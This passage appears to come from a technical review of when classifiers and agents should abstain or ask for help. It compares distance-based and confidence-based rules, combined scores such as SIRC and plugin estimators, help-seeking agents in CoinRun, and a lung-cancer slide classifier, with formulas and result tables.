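*ShiftGuard* covers one training run of one network on one dataset. Resampling the test photographs gave a range of 0.091 to 0.110 for the difference in AUROC between distance and confidence, but this range doesn't account for variation between training runs. The paper also uses a simple distance score, which ignores correlations between features and assumes that each class forms a single cluster. Gogulapati did not test the full Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or the Trust Score. The experiments also included no shifted or unfamiliar data, where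 a distance rule is most useful.

### When unfamiliar inputs arrive

A distance rule that rarely abstains on familiar inputs can abstain more often on unfamiliar ones. The probability rule may act on those unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, which was one reason Lee and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-class example with centroids at ±2, suppose that unfamiliar inputs lie evenly around a circle of radius 8 centred midway between the classes. The distance rule abstains on all of them. The probability rule abstains only where the circle crosses the strip between the classes, which is 4.4% of its length. This is lower than the rule's 6.8% abstention rate on familiar inputs. If the circle's radius were 80, the rate would fall to 0.4%.

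If a share $q$ of all inputs is unfamiliar, and a rule abstains on a share $A_F$ of familiar inputs and $A_U$ of unfamiliar ones, its overall abstention rate is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_F + q\,A_U .$$

With centroids at ±2, the distance rule abstains more often overall than the probability rule when unfamiliar inputs exceed 3% of the total. With centroids at ±1, where the probability rule abstains on half of the familiar inputs, that threshold rises to 35%. Which rule abstains more often can therefore change after deployment if the share of unfamiliar inputs changes, even if the network and the rules' thresholds stay the same.

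Real scores separate the two kinds of input less cleanly. If a fifth of photographs were unfamiliar, then at the rates Sun and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the confidence rule would abstain on 12% of all photographs and the nearest-neighbour rule on 18%. Feature collapse would remove this difference between the rules.

*Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) tested networks trained on handwritten digits with both digits and photographs from CIFAR-10. One network learns a representative point for each class and classifies inputs by their distance to those points. With a single threshold, it accepted more than 99% of the digits and abstained on more than 99% of the photographs. An ordinary softmax network could not do both at any threshold. Colour photographs are easy to tell from digits, and the two networks also differed in training, so the distance score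 may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result shows that one distance rule can act on almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the inputs.

The abstention rate also affects which score appears better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) compares two scores at fixed abstention rates on two classifiers of internet traffic, one that separates malicious from harmless traffic and one that recognises eight kinds of application. ODIN is a form of softmax confidence computed at a higher temperature after a small change to the input. GradBP measures the size of the gradient the input would produce if training continued. Neither is a distance rule, so the study provides evidence about abstention rates in general, not about how distance-based and probability-based rules differ. The table gives the share of unfamiliar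 traffic that each score withheld.

| Overall abstention rate | Malicious or harmless, ODIN | Malicious or harmless, GradBP | Applications, ODIN | Applications, GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| 30% | 66% | 82% | 70% | 59% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 92% | 84% |

At a 10% abstention rate, the two scores perform almost equally well on both tasks. At higher rates, GradBP is clearly better on the first task and ODIN on the second. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the traffic in the first task was unfamiliar, so a classifier that abstained on 10% of inputs could withhold at most 40% of the unfamiliar traffic. Both scores were fairly close to that limit, so they could not differ much at that rate.

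Higher abstention rates withhold more familiar traffic. In the first task, raising the rate from 30% to 50% increased the share of familiar traffic that ODIN withheld from 18% to 41%, while accuracy on accepted traffic stayed at 87%. With GradBP, the share rose from 12% to 33%, but accuracy rose from 93% to 99%. Meiri and colleagues note that there is no standard abstention rate and that the 95% convention doesn't suit every use. If a system can discard half of its traffic, its designers should choose a score based on results at a 50% abstention rate.

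### Agents that ask for help

Game-playing programs and robots also decide at every step whether to act or abstain. Many use softmax probabilities to choose each move from a fixed list. A program acts by making its own move, and when it is unsure it can abstain by asking a person or a more capable program to choose instead. Studies of such agents often report how frequently they ask for help.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested both families of rules in CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run to the right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. A second agent, trained on levels like these, supplied the move whenever the first one asked for help.

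The probability rules used the agent's confidence, its entropy or similar scores. The distance rule was Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats distance from the centre as a sign of unfamiliarity. Trinh and colleagues applied it to both the screen image and the agent's features.

Every threshold came from the scores seen in training. For example, a confidence threshold at the 20th percentile would make the agent ask on 20% of training steps. On the changed levels, where the coin had been moved, the probability rules still asked on a share of steps very close to the chosen percentile. Moving the coin therefore did not make the agent noticeably less certain overall, and how often it asked depended almost entirely on the percentile the designer chose.

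The rules differed more in when the agent asked for help. With the probability rules, it asked mostly after reaching the wall at the far right, when it had already missed the coin. With Deep SVDD on its own features, it asked throughout the level and reached the coin more often for the same amount of help. But its requests seemed unrelated to the coin, and asking at random moments worked about as well. Asking at random also clearly beat the probability rules, probably because more of the help came early enough to matter.

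Trinh and colleagues then trained policies on the test levels to measure how well an agent could choose when to ask for help. A policy that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy that saw only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The likely reason is that the agent's features contained no information about the coin, since the agent could win in training by running to the right. As with feature collapse, no rule based on those features could recover the missing information.

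*Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), extended the comparison to 19 tasks in simple mazes, video games and simulated robotics. Each request for help reduced the agent's reward by a fraction of the average reward per step. The researchers tested several fractions up to 1, at which an agent that always asked would earn about zero reward. Rules based on probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 tasks. No method was best in more than three tasks, and asking at random was again among the strongest methods.

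These results measure reward after a penalty for requesting help, and they don't show how often each rule led to a request. The method of choosing thresholds may also have put Deep SVDD at a disadvantage. For the probability and logit rules, Danesh and colleagues tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of the scores, which gives a range of request rates from never to always. For Deep SVDD, they tried evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest scores. If nearly all the scores lay between 0 and 1 but one was 10, thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on would lead to requests either all the time or hardly ever.

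How often a physical robot receives human help can differ widely between methods, even on the same task. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) measured how much help a robot arm received while learning to insert a block. When disagreement among several networks triggered the requests, a person had to help on 26% of steps. The rate was 6% when the person decided when to step in, and 5% with the study's own method, in which the robot could first ask a clarifying question. In simulation, the corresponding rates were 27%, 20% and 6%. None of the three methods is a distance rule, so these results can't show whether distance-based or probability-based rules lead to more requests, but they do show that letting a robot ask a quick question can reduce the need for more demanding help.

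## Rules that use both signals

A deployed classifier may receive both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, and a rule that uses only one kind of score will accept many inputs that the other kind would reject. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, extended the cost argument behind Chow's rule to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their result shows how the two signals should be combined and gives a standard for judging the practical designs.

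### The best rule for a mixture

Suppose that a mistake on a familiar input costs 1, abstaining on a familiar input costs $c$, and acting on an unfamiliar input costs $d$. Correct answers cost nothing, and neither does abstaining on an unfamiliar input. As before, $q(x)$ is the density of familiar inputs, $u(x)$ the density of unfamiliar ones, $\pi$ the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and $\eta_k(x)$ the probability of class $k$ if the input is familiar. At a point $x$, the expected costs are

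$$\text{acting: } (1-\pi)\,q(x)\bigl(1-\max_k \eta_k(x)\bigr) + \pi\,u(x)\,d, \qquad \text{abstaining: } (1-\pi)\,q(x)\,c .$$

Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,q(x)$ shows that the classifier should abstain when

$$1-\max_k \eta_k(x) \;+\; d\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{u(x)}{q(x)} \;>\; c .$$

The left side adds a term for ambiguity to a term for unfamiliarity. Narasimhan and colleagues include the share $\pi$ in the costs, but the rule is the same. Where familiar inputs never occur, $q(x)$ is zero and the classifier should always abstain.

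Each single-signal rule is a special case. If no unfamiliar inputs arrive, or if acting on them incurs no loss, the unfamiliarity term vanishes and Chow's rule remains. If mistakes on familiar inputs incur no loss, the rule depends only on the ratio of $u$ to $q$. If $u$ is also constant, the result is a density rule.

The sum can exceed $c$ even when neither term does. Take the two-class example with centroids at ±2, and suppose a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar and spread evenly over a 20-by-20 square centred between the classes. Let $c$ be 0.1 and $d$ be 1. At the point (0.65, 1.9), confidence is 0.93, so the ambiguity term is 0.07. The unfamiliarity term is 0.05. The total is 0.12, so the classifier should abstain. Under either of the two separate rules used earlier, it would label the input, because confidence is above 0.9 and the nearest centroid is 2.33 away, just inside the limit of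 2.45.

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that abstaining based on confidence alone can perform arbitrarily badly when unfamiliar inputs come from a class missing from the training set. Suppose an input has a 20% chance of being a 1, a 10% chance of being a 7 and a 70% chance of being a symbol the classifier has never seen. A classifier trained only on digits divides all its probability among the digits, so its confidence in "1" is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. For an input that is certainly a digit, with a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 7, its confidence is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.65, the classifier abstains on the certain digit but labels the first input a 1, even though that input is probably not a digit.

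The best rule needs $u$ and $\pi$, which designers seldom know. Practical designs replace the ratio with a distance measure, and they differ mainly in how they combine this measure with the softmax output.

### Two thresholds in sequence

The simplest design tests distance first and entropy second. The classifier abstains and reports an input as unfamiliar if it lies too far from the training data, or as ambiguous if it is close enough but its entropy is too high. Otherwise, it returns its prediction. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty computes both scores with one network.

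An input must pass both tests, so their order doesn't affect which inputs the classifier acts on, but it does affect the reason reported for abstaining. The point (0, 6) in the two-class example fails both tests. If the classifier tested entropy first, it would report the point as ambiguous and might send it to a second reader, who could not help.

Separate thresholds approximate the best rule reasonably well. If each threshold is set to match the losses, the classifier abstains whenever either term exceeds $c$, and so does the best rule. The two rules differ only where both terms are at most $c$ but their sum exceeds $c$, as at (0.65, 1.9). The expected loss from acting there is at most twice the loss from abstaining.

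A classifier that uses both tests also abstains on more familiar inputs than one that uses either test alone. In the example, it abstains on 6.8% of familiar inputs with only a confidence threshold of 0.9, and on 4.0% with only a distance limit of 2.45. Few inputs fail both tests, so applying them in sequence raises the rate to about 10%.

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, used two thresholds to decide when a learner should request help from a person. The learner drove a simulated car at 60 miles an hour among slower traffic, and at each step it stayed in its lane or moved one lane left or right. It chose its own action only if a person had already demonstrated what to do in a similar situation and its classifier was confident enough. Otherwise it paused and requested help, and the person's answer became a new training example.

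The rule included a distance test because confidence can be high in places without data. If the training examples form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle. The distance limit was three times the average distance between a demonstrated situation and its nearest neighbour. Each decision boundary had its own confidence threshold, equal to the average confidence of the mistakes it produced on held-out examples.

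With these thresholds, the car stopped requesting demonstrations after 504 and then spent 1.9% of a test drive in contact with other cars. With one fixed confidence threshold chosen by hand, it needed 1,008 demonstrations and spent 3.8% of the drive in contact. When the person chose all the demonstrations without being told what the learner was unsure about, the car spent 2.7% of the drive in contact after 1,300 demonstrations. The comparison shows that adjusting the confidence thresholds helped, but no version left out the distance test, so its separate effect is unknown.

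Most of the remaining collisions happened when the car merged too close to another vehicle. Neither threshold can catch such mistakes, because the car was highly confident and the kind of situation was familiar. Chernova and Veloso brought collisions to zero, after 703 demonstrations in total, by letting the person correct the car after it made a mistake. Corrections without requests for help also brought collisions to zero, after only 547 demonstrations, but the car caused 48% more collisions while learning.

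Requests about unfamiliar situations stop as demonstrations accumulate, but requests about ambiguous ones may continue. When a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, a person will sometimes go left and sometimes right. More demonstrations then leave confidence low, so the learner keeps asking even though either side is a good choice. Chernova and Veloso later extended the method to recognise such choices.

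### Keeping the softmax ranking with SIRC

Adding a distance score can spoil the ranking of familiar inputs, on which confidence is usually better. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed a combination to avoid this, called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). Written so that a high score means abstaining, the version based on confidence is

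$$s = (1-p_{\max})\left(1 + e^{-b(t-a)}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma, \quad b = \frac{1}{\sigma} ,$$

where $t$ is a second score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on familiar data. One choice for $t$ is the length of the feature vector, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Another is the negative of the residual, the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the familiar features.

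For a typical familiar input, $t$ equals $\mu$ and the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking is almost the same as with confidence alone. When $t$ is six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 21. A prediction with a confidence of 0.98 then scores 0.42 instead of 0.02, so the classifier abstains if the threshold is 0.1.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Each column shows how well a score separates correct predictions from the inputs named in its heading, and the last column gives the average AUROC over nine sets of unfamiliar images. ViM is an earlier method that adds the residual to the energy score.

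| Score | Mistakes | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Residual alone | 0.476 | 0.585 |
| SIRC, confidence and residual | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| Entropy | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM, energy and residual | 0.806 | 0.923 |

SIRC improved the detection of unfamiliar images without worsening the detection of mistakes. The improvement was modest on average and came mostly from images unlike photographs of objects, such as random noise and textures. On new classes that resembled the familiar ones, SIRC using confidence and the residual did no better than confidence alone.

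SIRC also did almost as well as entropy alone when the second score failed. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than guessing. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 45% of these frames, compared with 14% for energy alone. SIRC, which added the residual to entropy, accepted 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone.

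Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the best rule doesn't have SIRC's form. The best rule adds its terms, while SIRC multiplies them, so SIRC can't reject a very confident prediction on distance alone. With a confidence of 0.9999 and a second score six standard deviations below the mean, $s$ is only 0.002, and the classifier accepts the prediction. Multiplying protects SIRC against a bad second score, but it also lets through inputs that are both unfamiliar and confidently classified, which distance rules are meant to catch.

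SIRC's default settings don't suit every network. When Heng and Soh tried it on a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, AURC on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 91 with confidence alone to 163 with SIRC (in thousandths; lower is better). On EVA, a large image network trained on ImageNet labels, it rose from 33 to 37.

### Unfamiliarity as an extra class

Another way to let the signals compete is to turn distance into a logit of its own. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, add one entry to the softmax layer after training:

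$$p_{\text{unfamiliar}} = \frac{e^{\tau(g)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j} + e^{\tau(g)}} ,$$

where $g$ is a distance or other measure of unfamiliarity and $\tau$ is a curve that converts it to the scale of the logits. The classifier abstains when the extra entry is the largest. For the scrawl from the start, with logits of 4.0 for "1", 3.8 for "7" and 0 for the rest, a value of 2 for $\tau(g)$ gives probabilities of 0.48 for "1", 0.39 for "7" and 0.06 for "unfamiliar". If the same logits came with a $\tau(g)$ of 6, the probability of "unfamiliar" would be 0.79.

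The first set of probabilities shows that the scrawl is ambiguous, but the classifier still returns "1". To abstain on ambiguous inputs, it also needs a threshold on the largest class probability. If the probabilities were exact, applying that threshold would mean comparing the total chance of a wrong answer, whether from unfamiliarity or ambiguity, with the penalty for abstaining.

Fitting $\tau$ requires labelled familiar data that the classifier was not trained on, but no unfamiliar data. The designer finds the 5% of these inputs with the largest $g$, relabels them "unfamiliar", and chooses the curve that minimises cross-entropy. The extra probability is therefore calibrated to the outer edge of the familiar data, and can't reflect how often shoes arrive or where their features fall.

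On ImageNet, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the method with a plain threshold set to reject the same 5%. With nearest-neighbour distance as $g$, the extra class reduced the share of unfamiliar photographs on which the classifier acted by 7.4 percentage points for plants and animals and by 5.1 points for a set of near classes. Errors on familiar classes in unusual forms rose slightly, by 1.0 point for corrupted photographs and 0.7 points for artistic renditions. With Mahalanobis distance, the extra class gave no gain on one difficult set of near classes.

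The two methods disagree on two groups of inputs. When the distance is moderate and all the logits are small, the extra class can win, making the classifier abstain where the plain threshold would let it act. When the distance is large but one logit is even larger, the classifier acts where the plain threshold would make it abstain. The extra class helps if more unfamiliar inputs fall in the first group than in the second. The logits of a ReLU network can grow without limit far from the data, so the extra-class method is safe there only if $\tau(g)$ grows faster than they do.

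The held-out data must also be separate from the data used to fit the distance score. With Mahalanobis distance and the plain threshold, the error rate was 24.9% on the images used to set the threshold and 34.1% on new ones. This rate counts abstentions on familiar images as errors. Such a gap would arise if the images used to set the threshold had also been used to fit the class means and covariance.

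### Ratios of correct to wrong predictions

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh divide inputs only by whether the classifier's prediction is right, not by whether the input is familiar. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Applied to abstention, the lemma implies that thresholding the ratio $p_c/p_w$ accepts the fewest mistakes among all rules that withhold a given share of correct predictions. Here $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right, and $p_w$ is the density of those it gets wrong.

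To estimate the ratio, they sort the training examples into those that the classifier labels correctly and those that it labels wrongly. Let $u_i$ be the distance from the new features to the $i$-th nearest correctly labelled example, and $v_i$ the distance to the $i$-th nearest wrongly labelled one. Their nearest-neighbour score is

$$s_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ln v_i - \ln u_i\right) ,$$

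and a high value supports acting. If the correctly labelled neighbours are 2 units away and the wrongly labelled ones 6, the score is 1.10. If both are 2 units away, it is 0. A second version subtracts Mahalanobis distances to the two groups in the same way.

They then add a multiple of the gap between the two largest logits, weighted so that neither part dominates. The table gives average AURC in thousandths, over seven tests for CLIP and four for EVA. The tests mix ordinary ImageNet photographs with images of familiar classes in unusual forms. The distance columns use nearest neighbours for CLIP and Mahalanobis distance for EVA.

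| Network | Plain distance | Correct-versus-wrong distance | Logit gap | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98 | 59 | 57 | 50 |
| EVA | 56 | 42 | 41 | 39 |

Most of the improvement in the distance score came from separating correct examples from wrong ones. This is consistent with the Trust Score results, which also come from comparing two distances. The sum then improved slightly on the logit gap. On product reviews, the gain was even smaller, from 122 with confidence to 119 with the best sum.

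The weak point is the estimate of $p_w$, which relies on misclassified training examples. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly misclassifies few examples, all from familiar classes. For a digit classifier, the estimate includes no pictures of shoes, so a shoe gets a low score only if it lies relatively close to the digits the classifier got wrong.

### Softmax that flattens away from the data

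Instead of adding a score to the softmax output, a classifier can use distance to change how sharp that output is. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, does this for classifiers built on language models. The method trains a small extra layer on the model's features and replaces softmax with

$$p_k = \frac{(2+n)^{\delta z_k}}{\sum_j (2+n)^{\delta z_j}} .$$

The similarity $n$ is the number of consecutive training examples, starting from the nearest, that the model classifies correctly and gives the same prediction as the input. For each class, the method also computes the share of held-out examples that lie farther from their nearest training example than the input does from its own. The distance term $\delta$ is the smallest of these shares. If the input is farther from its nearest training example than every held-out example of at least one class, $\delta$ is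 0 and every class gets the same probability.

In a two-class problem with logits of 2 and 0, ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.88. The new formula gives 0.99 if the 100 nearest training examples all agree and the distance is typical ($\delta = 0.5$). At the same distance, confidence drops to 0.67 if the nearest example disagrees, which makes $n = 0$. If all 100 agree but only 5% of held-out examples lie farther out, confidence is 0.61. Unlike in SIRC, either conflicting neighbours or a large distance is enough to lower confidence.

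A labelled calibration set then determines which predictions to accept. The procedure looks for a minimum similarity above which every class meets the target, 95% in these experiments. If it finds none, the classifier abstains on every input.

Schmaltz trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews and tested them on new reviews and on social media posts. Another classifier judged whether short statements were true, and a language model wrote its test statements. The table gives the results for Phi-3.5, a small language model. The softmax rows use a similar extra layer and a confidence threshold of 0.95.

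| Test data | Rule | Share accepted | Accuracy when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | softmax | 84% | 99% |
| Film reviews | similarity, distance and magnitude | 68% | 99% |
| Social media posts | softmax | 9% | 85% |
| Social media posts | similarity, distance and magnitude | 1% | 100% |
| Statements | softmax | 41% | 87% |
| Statements | similarity, distance and magnitude | 12% | 100% |

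The combined rule kept its accuracy on unfamiliar text by abstaining on most of it. It accepted only about 30 of the 245 statements and judged every accepted statement true. With Mixtral, a larger model, the calibration procedure found no acceptable threshold for the statements, so the classifier abstained on all of them.

Many of the withheld answers could have been right. When Schmaltz applied a 0.95 threshold to Phi-3.5's own probabilities for "yes" and "no", the model's answers were accepted for 96% of the social media posts, and 78% of those answers were right. Accepting only 1% of posts may still be the better choice for automatic processing where a mistake is very serious, but it is almost useless to someone who wants most of the posts sorted.

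### When a sum ranks worse than its best part

Adding a distance score to a probability score also adds the distance score's noise. Suppose the probability score's averages for mistakes and correct predictions are two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Adding an unrelated distance score with the same spread and no information about mistakes lowers the AUROC to 0.84. The sum may still be worthwhile if it catches enough unfamiliar inputs, but it is worse at separating mistakes from correct predictions on familiar ones.

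Narasimhan and colleagues found that performance depends heavily on the choice of second score. They put existing scores into the formula for the best rule and tested it on ImageNet mixed with eight unfamiliar datasets. Their version of AURC, where lower is better, counts acting on an unfamiliar image three times as heavily as a mistake. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of celebrities' faces, AURC was 241 with confidence alone, 145 with confidence plus the residual, and 337 with confidence plus the length of the feature vector. Adding the residual helped on five of the eight datasets, and adding the length of the feature vector made the result worse on all eight. The formula is optimal only when its inputs are the true class probability and the true density ratio, and the length of a feature vector may be a poor substitute for the ratio.

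Too little data can have the same effect. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with CLIP, Heng and Soh measured an AURC of 48 for the logit gap alone. Adding the Mahalanobis version of their score, with 1% of the labelled images, raised this to 105, because about a dozen images per class are too few to estimate the averages. With 10% of the images, the AURC of the same sum was 42. The nearest-neighbour version needed less data, and adding it to the logit gap matched the logit gap alone even with about one labelled image per class.

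Combining the two scores doesn't always help, even with plentiful data. On artistic renditions, the logit gap alone had an AURC of 8.1, and adding the Mahalanobis version raised it to 10.9. Adding two such scores is optimal if they provide independent evidence about whether the prediction is right, but both come from the same features, so their evidence often overlaps. Gogulapati's attempt to combine scores in *ShiftGuard* also failed, and the sum that Li, Lu and colleagues tested brought no clear gain on near classes.

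The right weight for the unfamiliarity term depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, so a weight fitted to one mixture will be wrong for another. In the best rule, this weight is $d\pi/(1-\pi)$, which is about 11 times as large when 10% of inputs are unfamiliar as when 1% are. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of unfamiliar images and the relative penalties for errors, and found that plain confidence was best when mistakes on familiar images made up most of the total penalty. ViM and energy did better than confidence only as unfamiliar images became more common or errors on them were penalized more heavily, and never when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones.

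A designer with unlabelled data from actual use can estimate the density ratio directly. Suppose a share $\rho$ of these inputs is familiar, so that their density is $m(x) = \rho\,q(x) + (1-\rho)\,u(x)$. Narasimhan and colleagues train an extra output to tell the familiar training inputs from the unlabelled ones, which yields an estimate of $m/q$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{m(x)/q(x) - \rho}{1-\rho} .$$

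A small set of inputs that are certainly familiar supplies $\rho$, because $u$ is zero there and $m/q$ equals $\rho$.

The method works well if the unlabelled data contain the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive later. On CIFAR-100, with textures in both the unlabelled data and the test, it scored 218, compared with 402 for confidence and 318 for the formula that includes the feature vector's length. When the unlabelled data contained a general collection of images and the test used house numbers, the method scored 289, which was worse than the 223 for that formula, which needed no unlabelled data.

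### Lung cancer slides

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that combines several of these ideas. It classifies microscope slides of lung tumours as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, two common types of lung cancer that call for different treatment. The researchers tested it on archived slides, so the results show how it might perform in a clinic but not how pathologists would use it.

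The system divides each slide into hundreds or thousands of tiles and classifies them with SNGP, the distance-aware network described earlier. It handles ambiguity and unfamiliarity at separate stages. Many tiles show normal tissue or other regions that don't indicate the type of cancer, but they still carry the whole slide's label. Zhang and colleagues grouped the training tiles into three clusters by their features and found that neither cancer type dominated in one of them. They discarded this cluster, which held two thirds of the tiles, and retrained the network. Accuracy per patient rose by 2.8% on slides from the same source and by 8.1% on slides from another source.

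The next stage rejects slides that don't show lung cancer at all. It scores slides by average tile confidence, which worked better in this network than the distance-aware variance from SNGP's last layer. The AUROC for telling other cancers from lung cancer was 0.876 for an ordinary network, 0.898 for SNGP and 0.949 for SNGP without the ambiguous tiles. This agrees with the explanation from Pearce, Mukhoti and their colleagues that low confidence is a better sign of unfamiliarity when few familiar inputs are ambiguous.

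For slides that pass, conformal prediction returns one cancer type or both, and the system abstains if the result is both. With a target of including the true type for 95% of patients, the system abstained on about 15 patients, and wrong diagnoses fell from 14 to fewer than 4.

That target assumes every slide shows lung cancer. When half the patients had other cancers and were not screened out, the answers included the correct diagnosis for only 48% of patients. Screening can restore the target, but a threshold that caught 99% of the other cancers also rejected 39% of the lung cancers. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a looser threshold and compensate for the other cancers it misses by returning both lung cancer types more often. This kept the share of correct answers close to 95% across a wide range of proportions of other cancers, and the system abstained more as that proportion grew.
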